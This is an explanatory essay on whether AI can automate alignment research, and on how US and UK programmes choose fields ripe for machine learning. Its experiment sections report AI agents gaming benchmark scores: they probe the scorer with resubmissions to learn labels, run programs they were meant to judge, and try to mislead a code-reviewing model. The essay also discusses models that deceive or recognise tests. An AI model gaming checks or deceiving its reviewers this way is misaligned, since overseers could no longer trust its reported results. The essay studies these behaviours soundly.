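The properties in verifier's law, such as speed and low noise, do not include whether the check is safe to carry out. Charlie Griffin, also at the UK AI Security Institute, considers this gap in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026). There is often a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to patients reveals whether it works, but they may die if it doesn't. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may reveal little about its effect on patients.

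Griffin compares three ways to train an AI to make money: rewarding it for the value of a pretend trading account, a real trading account or a whole company. With each step, the feedback becomes more direct and the risks gradually grow, but even a reckless firm could probably learn from several failures. Capabilities research is similar, because good ideas eventually produce better benchmark scores.

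The most direct experiment for alignment, which nobody can run, is to release a misaligned system far more capable than people, observe the catastrophe and correct the training. At the safe end, developers could reward research that looks good to human evaluators, but this would teach agents to produce convincing work whether or not it is right. Griffin asks whether there are useful tasks between these extremes, with feedback that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct. If capabilities research has many more such tasks, it could advance faster than alignment research even if alignment is solvable in principle.

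Every attempt at one of Rittel and Webber's wicked problems also has consequences, but a government can at least see how its pandemic plan turned out and do better next time. In the worst case Griffin describes, there may be no chance to try again.

### Nine agents and one score

The case that much of alignment research passes the tests rests on two experiments by researchers working with Anthropic, both published in 2026. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given a team of AI agents a stand-in for a problem people may one day face, that of supervising AI more capable than themselves. A small, weak language model acts as the teacher and labels examples, often wrongly. The agents must find a way to train a larger, stronger model on those labels so that it does better than its teacher.

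The score is the performance gap recovered. If the weak teacher is right W% of the time, the student S%, and the same student C% when it trains on correct labels, then

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W).

Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the student could reach 80% with correct labels. A student that scores 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that scores 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the task of predicting which of two chat answers people preferred, and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, access to a forum for sharing results with the others and a remote server that scored its predictions, but no instructions on what steps to follow.

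One of their methods trained the strong model only on the half of the examples where the weak teacher's label best fitted the strong model's own way of grouping similar texts. It recovered 0.75 of the gap.

The methods' results in other subjects are a better guide to their value than the score of 0.97, because the agents could submit answers as often as they liked, which in effect made the test set part of their training. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse.

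Wen and colleagues also used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system to try a method that had scored 0.78 on the small models. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they drew out the larger model's own judgements too crudely, and they tested only one idea, so the trial is weak evidence about the other methods. But it is the only test of these methods at the scale a company would use.

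The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher.
- In coding, where the task was to say whether a program was correct, agents simply ran the program.
- Some changed their answer to a single question, resubmitted, and looked at whether the score rose. This revealed the correct label, and they used it on the five questions they were least sure about.

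The team disqualified these entries and found that only a very low limit on submissions, about ten over hundreds of hours, would suppress such tricks. So even a well-defined task scored by a single number needed people to check how the agents had reached their scores.

### Ten failures and 1,601 methods

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reported a broader study of faults that developers want to remove from language models. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief), inventing facts, seeking power and obeying harmful requests in disguise. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They repeated a cycle:

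1. An agent reads a survey of earlier work and the other agents' results, then proposes a training method.
2. It writes a short paper explaining the method before it has any results, so that it cannot invent a justification afterwards.
3. A separate model reads the code and rejects it if it uses test data or copies answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trains a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
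5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents.

The score covered three to five benchmarks for each fault. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated what fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new method had closed. They took the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not succeed if it neglected one benchmark. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

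The paper's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the best result for each fault. The agents closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed score instead of doing what the user wants), 82% for deception and 67% for disguised harmful requests, but only 26% for sycophancy. They closed less than half of the gap on four of the ten faults.

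On all ten faults, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held in Petri, a tool that has one AI try to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The results did not generalise when agents worked towards only one benchmark, which is good evidence that the variety of proxies mattered.

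For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three faults, no human idea scored above zero once the check for lost abilities was applied. The comparison favours the agents a good deal, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest, and suggest that agents could supply promising methods for people to refine.

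Sixty further runs gave a better test of whether people's ideas help. Half began from one of the human ideas, and in the other half the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. But the agents mostly refined approaches already in the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own improved answers, which builds on work from 2023. Agents may need less human guidance on a fault that researchers have studied for years than on a new one.

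Chen and colleagues excluded 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a lucky score. Ten cases involved imitating the format of a benchmark, and eight were attempts to mislead the model that reviewed the code, with some overlap among the three groups. Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its fault. The count includes only cheating that another AI found in the records, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

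In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had closed 65% of the measured safety gap using about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%. This experiment is closer to what companies would want to do, but the evidence is weaker in that the agent was trying to improve the Petri score, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent test. The two models also scored 156 and 158 on a general index of ability, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the supervised model is far more capable.

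### Why the two sides read the results differently

The two camps know each other's work well. Bowkis and colleagues thank Leike for comments on their paper, and Chen and colleagues thank Bowkis. Neither disputes the other's facts. Anthropic says its researchers deliberately chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" and that most alignment problems are less neat. Chen and colleagues say they picked faults with existing benchmarks partly because Bowkis and colleagues had argued that automation is dangerous where human judgement is unreliable.

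They also changed their paper in that direction. The first version said that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The revised version says only that benchmarks chosen beforehand, rather than open-ended human judgement, determine whether a fix works. The change matters because people had selected those benchmarks and judged that they represented deception or sycophancy. The revised title also limits the claim to faults that are "well-characterized".

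The experiments are good evidence that AI can already do the measurable parts of alignment research, but they were not designed to test the rest. People disagree about how much the rest matters.

If time is what matters, the measurable parts decide a great deal. Let s be the share of researchers' time that goes on work agents can do, and suppose that agents do it k times faster. The research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

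1 / [(1 − s) + s/k].

If s is 90% and k is 100, research goes about nine times faster. If s is 50%, it goes at most twice as fast, however quick the agents are.

But time is a poor measure of importance here. A company might spend thousands of hours reducing measured faults and one afternoon deciding whether the combined evidence justifies releasing the next model. If that decision is wrong, the rest of the work may not help. Bowkis and colleagues place experiments like Wen's at an early stage of automation, where agents optimise against scores and people still make most of the judgements that safety depends on.

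Anthropic has a plan for connecting the two. If agents found a method of training strong models from weak supervision that worked on every kind of task, developers could use it to train AI to judge fuzzier questions, such as whether a research project is well planned. This is a good reason to choose the weak-to-strong problem over other measurable ones. However, Wen and colleagues could calculate their score only because they had the correct labels. On a task that nobody can mark, developers would have to infer from other tasks that the method had worked, and the uneven transfer from chat to coding suggests that this inference could be risky.

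### Leike's optimism and the replies to it

Leike has long thought that AI can help with alignment research. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike said that judging work is easier than producing it for many tasks, "including alignment research". Leike went further in January 2026 with *Alignment is not solved*, whose subtitle adds that alignment increasingly looks solvable.

The evidence mostly concerned models then in use. Early in 2025 Leike had been nervous because models trained heavily by reinforcement learning were cheating on tests and lying. Over the following months, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google misbehaved much less in automated audits like Petri's. Fairly simple changes to the training data had large effects. Leike calls these audits very imperfect but the best measure available.

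One worry is that the models had learned to recognise tests. Anthropic removed a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 more aware of being tested. The final model was both less aware and better behaved, so Leike thinks awareness explains only a small part of the progress.

Leike also says that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite working on them for much of the year, and that automated alignment research is such a task. The optimism rests on the argument that researchers need only a model that they can trust and that is as good at alignment research as they are, and do not have to align a superintelligence themselves. Because this is their own field, they can read what the model produces. The model could make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas, discarding most, and repeating the interesting experiments until the results were reliable.

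A reply under the post raised three objections. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model make the same ones. Research also requires fuzzy judgement throughout, even in deciding what to plot, so nobody can isolate that judgement and check it separately. And as models surpass human abilities, there will be fewer human examples to guide their judgement.

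Leike agreed that correlated errors are a concern but expected people to keep reviewing the important results for some time, so they could notice and avoid such errors. He thought most of the small judgements do not matter much. To the third objection, he answered that a model at human level can learn from data collected from alignment researchers, and that going far beyond that level would be left to the automated researcher.

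The second answer is probably right for a study like Chen's, where a poor choice of plot would not change which method scored best. It is less convincing for an overall safety assessment, which consists largely of judgements like that choice of plot. Carlsmith raises a problem for the idea that researchers can recognise good work because it is in their own field. Researchers already disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so some experts would judge a model to be "at the level of top experts" and others would not.

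Good behaviour in current models does not settle the question. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document written for colleagues at Anthropic, also describes most current language models as pretty well aligned. Redwood Research disagrees that even current models are well aligned. The larger question, which Griffin also identifies as a crux, is how much today's models can teach us about much more capable ones. Each model is a fairly good proxy for the next if abilities grow in small steps, but may not be if they jump.

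### Other sciences that rely on proxies

A field can be ripe for machine learning even if it relies on proxies. DeepMind's crystal project used calculated energy as a proxy for whether chemists could make a crystal, and the antibiotic search used bacterial growth in a dish as a proxy for whether a drug would cure patients. Researchers could then make the crystal or test the drug further to see how accurate the proxy was.

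Drug developers do this in stages, moving from cell cultures to animals, then to a few volunteers, then to large trials. A failure at any stage can be tragic, but it is limited, and over decades researchers learn from these failures which laboratory results to distrust. Alignment researchers can do something similar for mild faults. Because millions of people use current models, developers can find out whether a model that scored well on sycophancy tests still flatters its users. But nobody has a limited trial for a system that would behave well until it was powerful enough to do otherwise.

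Physicists can be wrong for longer than alignment researchers without putting people in danger. Bowkis and colleagues recall that 19th-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up, and nobody was in danger in the meantime. Psychologists correct their mistakes less well because their hypotheses are harder to test with confidence, and economists often cannot run controlled experiments. Alignment researchers can experiment far more freely than either group, as long as the question concerns a model that already exists.

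Engineers who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, face the most similar problem. They too must combine partial evidence before anyone finds out whether they were right. One proposed method is to draw a network showing which pieces of evidence depend on which, so that ten papers resting on the same assumption do not count as ten independent pieces of evidence. This would work if the engineers knew about the assumption, but the dangerous assumptions are likely to be the ones nobody has noticed.

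Bowkis and colleagues suggest making fuzzy tasks measurable by finding versions with known answers. Researchers could take finished projects too recent for a model to have seen, give an agent the early notes and compare its conclusions with what happened. Carlsmith similarly suggests having physicists who don't know string theory try to reproduce recent results in it with an AI's help. Either experiment would make part of the problem measurable, much as the organisers of CASP did for protein structure prediction by withholding solved structures.

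They also propose a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. The share of errors found would be a clear score, and a rising score would be encouraging. But the contest can include only errors that a person or agent thought to plant, and Bowkis and colleagues' argument mainly concerns errors that neither people nor agents would recognise.

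## How do governments and funders decide which fields are ready?

DeepMind's science unit takes on about two problems a year and can examine each one closely. A government that wants AI to speed up research has to choose among whole fields, usually by a deadline, and defend its choice to people who care about cheaper energy or new medicines. Recent American and British plans both start from national needs and mostly postpone judging which fields are ripe for machine learning.

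### The Genesis Mission starts from importance

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with an executive order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The programme, run by the US Department of Energy, aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The order gave the Secretary of Energy 60 days to list at least 20 challenges "of national importance" in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The only criterion related to ripeness was that the Secretary had to judge that each challenge had "potential to be addressed" by the programme, and the order does not define potential.

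The Secretary had 90 days from the signing to identify available computers, 120 to identify the first data sets, and 240 to review the laboratories' robots. The Department therefore had to name its challenges before it had to take stock of these resources, though it presumably knew its own data and machines fairly well.

The Department of Energy published 26 challenges in February 2026 (Nuclear News, *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security*, 2026). Its list, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, describes each under four headings: challenge, AI solution, justification and national impact. In nuclear cleanup, for example, the challenge is about 90 million gallons of highly radioactive waste, and the AI solution is a model trained on more than 30 years of operating records.

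Most of the entries explain why the Department, rather than AI, suits the problem, by listing the Department's laboratories, computers, data and partners. An institution can be well prepared to work on a problem that is not ripe for machine learning.

Some items on the list meet the tests in earlier sections better than others. Tuning particle accelerators resembles plasma control, because operators have extensive records and physicists can simulate the beam. For quantum algorithms, the Department points to the huge number of possible operations, which is the search-space condition. The Department also lists "Unifying Physics from Quarks to the Cosmos", which has no agreed score and which it says will require breakthroughs in machine learning. In biotechnology, it expects the work to teach AI to learn from "sparse, noisy data", so it treats a shortage of data as a problem for AI to overcome.

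The Department of Energy fact sheet *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges Team* helps explain the list. It describes the government's priorities as "stress tests" for a new shared platform of data, models and computers. A difficult problem can be a good stress test even if nobody solves it.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* that the programme's challenges come largely from projects already under way at the national laboratories. It recommends choosing far fewer, since the Manhattan Project, to which the executive order compares the programme, had one goal. It also wants outcomes that Congress can measure. Some challenges have them, such as nuclear energy, where the Department of Energy aims to deploy reactors at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half. For others, the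 only stated goal is to accelerate discovery.

IFP concedes that choosing fewer would be politically hard, because some laboratories would gain more than others, and members of Congress representing those that gained less might object. That pressure probably affects any national list, though it has nothing to do with ripeness.

### Testing projects for nine months

The Department considers ripeness more directly when it chooses projects. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads Genesis, said some problems lack suitable data and others need better methods than now exist. He said a well-suited problem probably has "good data scaling laws", meaning that a model keeps improving as its size and training data grow.

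A scaling law often takes the form

E(N) = a·N^(−b),

where E is the model's error, N is the amount of data, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate by training on data sets of different sizes. If each doubling of the data cuts the error by 29%, b is 0.5, and halving the error takes four times as much data. If each doubling cuts it by 10%, b is about 0.15, and halving the error takes nearly 100 times as much. The test therefore gives a rough price for further progress.

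Unlike the three-part test, it also measures whether the problem has structure that a model can learn. A model trained on failed attempts to open a safe, for example, would not improve with more of them. The test can also detect noisy measurements, and a funder using it would probably have learned not to buy more solubility data of the same quality.

However, funders can only test a field that already has data and a way to score results. Gil's example of success was a model from Brookhaven National Laboratory built on 300 petabytes of particle collisions, more data than most fields could gather. The test's result also depends on the machine learning method used. A funder who relied on Rasp and Thuerey's scaling results in 2020 would have rejected weather forecasting two years before machine learning succeeded at it.

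The Department wrote a version of this test into its main call for applications, *The Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2026). In Phase I, a team receives $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to show whether its approach has an "AI advantage". It can do this with better predictions, faster experiments, or performance that improves with more data or computing. Phase II lasts three years. The call offered about $294 million in total.

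In October 2026, the Department of Energy announced 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million, or about $13 million each (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). A Phase I award therefore costs about a twentieth as much as the average Phase II award. Even if nine in ten Phase I projects went no further, funding all of them would add only about half to the cost of each Phase II project.

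The test has two weaknesses. Teams may propose their own measures of success, which leaves room for the weak baselines that made so much work on differential equations look better than it was. Teams must also apply for Phase II before the nine-month test ends. The Department of Energy announced the first projects on 22 July (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026), and the call set a 17 December deadline for Phase II applications. Phase I teams will therefore have at most five months of results when they apply.

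The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026) describes an April amendment that added the availability of computing to the factors officials may consider when choosing projects. Gil had told Brookhaven staff that the gap between the computing power that researchers could use and what the laboratories have is "massive". A project that is otherwise ready may therefore have to wait until enough computing is available.

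### The British choice of five fields

The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) commits up to £137 million, mostly to five areas: engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technologies. The government chose them based on existing British strength, fit with its wider industrial strategy, and opportunities for progress with AI. Only the last criterion concerns ripeness. The government did not publish scores for any of the criteria, so outsiders cannot tell how much each one counted. UKRI, the country's main public research funder, has since adopted the same five areas for its own plans.

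The strategy is more specific about what makes a field ready, attributing AlphaFold's success to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held 172,816 structures by 2020. The government argues that materials science, fluid dynamics and neuroscience have no equivalent of AlphaFold because they lack a comparable archive.

This is only partly right, because solvers and quantum calculations already supply plenty of data for fluid dynamics and crystal prediction. More data would help in both fields only if it came from measurements, such as records of which crystals did and did not form in the furnace.

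The government also plans to fund ways to check results. It wants research communities to build more contests like CASP, which tests predictions of protein structure, and suggests one on predicting tiny defects in fusion reactor materials. Such contests give a field an agreed scoring method and a hidden test set, which many fields with plenty of data still lack.

The British plan's first "mission" has a checkable goal, which is to develop trial-ready drugs within 100 days by 2030. But a trial-ready drug is only a proxy for a treatment that works, and trials take years. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist and journalist Tim Requarth criticises funders for treating AI as a "magic accelerant" and quotes a comparison with adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay. The plan includes some work on speeding up trials but concentrates on the earlier stages.

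The table compares the documents on six criteria.

| Criterion | White House order | Department of Energy list of 26 challenges | Department of Energy funding call | UK government strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National priority | Main criterion | Part of every entry | Projects must fit a listed topic | One of three grounds |
| Data | Officials identify them after listing the challenges | Often cited as a strength, sometimes admitted to be sparse | Teams can show that more data improves results | Money for new data sets |
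| Computing | Officials identify it after listing the challenges | Often cited as a strength | A factor in selection | Up to 1.4 million processor hours for one project |
| Skills | Later fellowships and training | Existing laboratory staff | Teams must combine different kinds of institution | At least 1,000 doctoral researchers in five years |
| Checkable goals | Yearly report on results | In some entries | Main purpose of Phase I | A dated first mission and new contests |
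| Expected benefit | National importance | Claimed in every entry, seldom estimated | Potential for a "transformative" capability | Preference for near-term impact |

Only the funding call requires projects to show they are ready before they get most of the money. The choices in the executive order and the list are based mainly on importance. The British strategy uses both importance and ripeness, and it does the most of the four documents to improve the inputs that ripeness depends on.

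### Assessments that went out of date

Even a public body with more expertise than most ministries can misjudge readiness. The 2021 roadmap of ECMWF, the European weather centre, gave little weight to the kind of machine-learning forecast that the centre was running every day four years later.

Gil draws a different lesson from an earlier Department programme, the Exascale Computing Project, which produced the first American computer able to do a billion billion calculations a second. Gil considers the project a success but thinks it focused too much on the computing office and too little on what physicists, chemists and biologists would do with the machine.

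Under Trump's order, the Energy Secretary must review the list of challenges every year in light of progress, national needs and the administration's priorities. A review of ripeness would also have to reconsider fields left off the list, because new data or a new method can change their prospects quickly.

### When research follows the data

Scientists who choose their own projects also favour fields with plenty of data, which could narrow science even if no funder intended it. The best evidence comes from the *Nature* study that Lubroth asked Kohli about. For that study, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

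A language model trained on titles and abstracts identified 310,957 papers that had used AI, or 0.75% of the total. When checked against experts' judgements, the model scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 means no missed papers and no false alarms.

In one study, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it led their first project after an average of 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 for those who did not. Because productive scientists may adopt new tools sooner, the researchers also compared people with similar early careers. The advantage remained, but they say they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

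To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another model to turn each paper into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For a sample of n papers at points p₁ to pₙ, they found the centre c, which is the average of the points, and defined the sample's knowledge extent as

KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖,

the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. For example, four papers on a line at 0, 2, 4 and 10 have their centre at 4 and an extent of 6. If the last paper were at 6 instead of 10, the centre would be at 3 and the extent would fall to 3.

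The extent of a set of papers depends on its farthest paper, so one unusual paper can change the result a great deal. The team therefore drew 1,000 samples in each field and compared the medians. The extent of the AI papers was 4.63% smaller than that of the other papers, and it was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI papers also clustered more on a second measure that does not depend on the farthest paper. Papers that cite the same AI paper cite each other 22% less than papers that cite the same non-AI paper, so researchers gather around popular AI results but build less on each other's work.

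These numbers show that research using AI covers less ground than other research. They do not show that the range of science as a whole has narrowed by nearly 5%, since AI papers were a tiny share of the total. The classifier also misses papers whose titles and abstracts don't mention AI, and most of the period studied came before large language models. Narrowing can also be useful. The team notes that concentrated attention helps scientists replicate results and turn them into practical solutions.

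The team found that researchers used AI more on topics where data was available, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority had almost no relation to AI use. A government that names a field as a priority may therefore see little AI research there unless it also pays for data. However, the evidence is a correlation, and most past funding priorities had nothing to do with AI, so a programme designed to bring AI into a field might do better than those priorities did.

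Kohli expects other fields to follow as they gather data, but individual scientists have little reason to gather it. If those who apply AI to existing data publish more and lead projects sooner, someone who spends five years measuring something new will probably fall behind them. Evans's group argues in the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise* that scientists' incentives will probably keep pushing them to optimise what is already known unless someone deliberately intervenes.

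### Paying to make a field ready

OpenBind is an attempt to make a problem ready for machine learning by producing more data. Drug designers want to predict how strongly a candidate drug will bind to a protein, but public data on this are limited. The UK government has invested £8 million in the OpenBind consortium, based at the Diamond Light Source research facility, which uses new experimental methods to produce data that are meant to lead to better models. The government expects the result to be the world's largest collection of data on how drugs interact with proteins.

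A simple calculation shows when this is worthwhile. Let p₀ be the chance that a problem will be solved without the new data, p₁ the chance with them, V the value of a solution and d the cost of the data. Ignoring other uses of the data, the purchase pays if

(p₁ − p₀)·V > d.

If good predictions of binding were worth £200 million, OpenBind's £8 million would have to raise the chance of success by more than four percentage points to be worth spending. That seems a modest requirement for the largest collection of its kind. But if a funder buys the wrong data, the chance of success doesn't rise and the money is wasted, however valuable success would be. For example, cell biologists had measured millions of undisturbed cells, but those data barely helped models predict how altered cells respond.

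Funders can reduce this risk by first buying a small sample and training models on increasing shares of it. The resulting scaling curve shows whether more data would help. Funders can also favour data that scientists would want anyway. The Protein Data Bank was open from 1971, and biologists used it for decades before DeepMind trained AlphaFold on it, so it would have been a good investment even if machine learning had never worked.

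The US is also paying to make fields ready for machine learning, although it describes the work as AI research. One of the 12 Phase II projects will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold so that models can train on it. One of the 26 challenges is to digitise more than eight decades of US nuclear records, many of which exist only as notes, printed pages or photographs.

Failed experiments are another possible source of data. About 95% of the molecules used to train the network that led to the discovery of halicin failed to stop the bacteria. Scientists rarely publish failures, and a model trained only on successes cannot learn what separates them from failures. The UK government plans three to five pilot schemes to collect failed results and hopes to persuade companies to share theirs. It will also work with Renaissance Philanthropy, a charitable funder, on a call for proposals for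 valuable new data sets.

Where physicists know the underlying laws, a funder can pay for simulations instead of measurements. Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used idle computers to produce Open Molecules 2025, a set of more than 100 million quantum-mechanical calculations. These calculations cost much less than experiments on the same molecules, but models trained on them will reproduce any errors they contain.

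There is also a good case for funding ripe fields, because they produce results quickly. The British government hopes that early successes will give other fields an example to copy. Politicians also need results to show, and a programme that could report only half-finished databases would be easy to cut. The President's budget request for 2027 included $1.2 billion for a new office that would support Genesis, but before the first awards, IFP reported that the House of Representatives had signalled it would leave the money out.

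Companies already spend heavily where results are likely to come soon. According to the UK government, three groups of companies that aim to automate scientific discovery have raised a combined total of almost $1 billion. Public money therefore probably adds less in ripe fields than in unready ones, because a company that paid for open data in an unready field could not keep the benefit to itself. IFP similarly advises the Department to be selective about building new models, where industry leads, and to keep producing data sets with its large instruments.

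Funding can't make every field ready for machine learning. Hao and colleagues point out that some of the most basic questions, such as those about the origins of natural phenomena, necessarily have little data. IFP recommends that the Department continue to support fields that lack the data or instruments AI needs, and to fund basic research outside Genesis.
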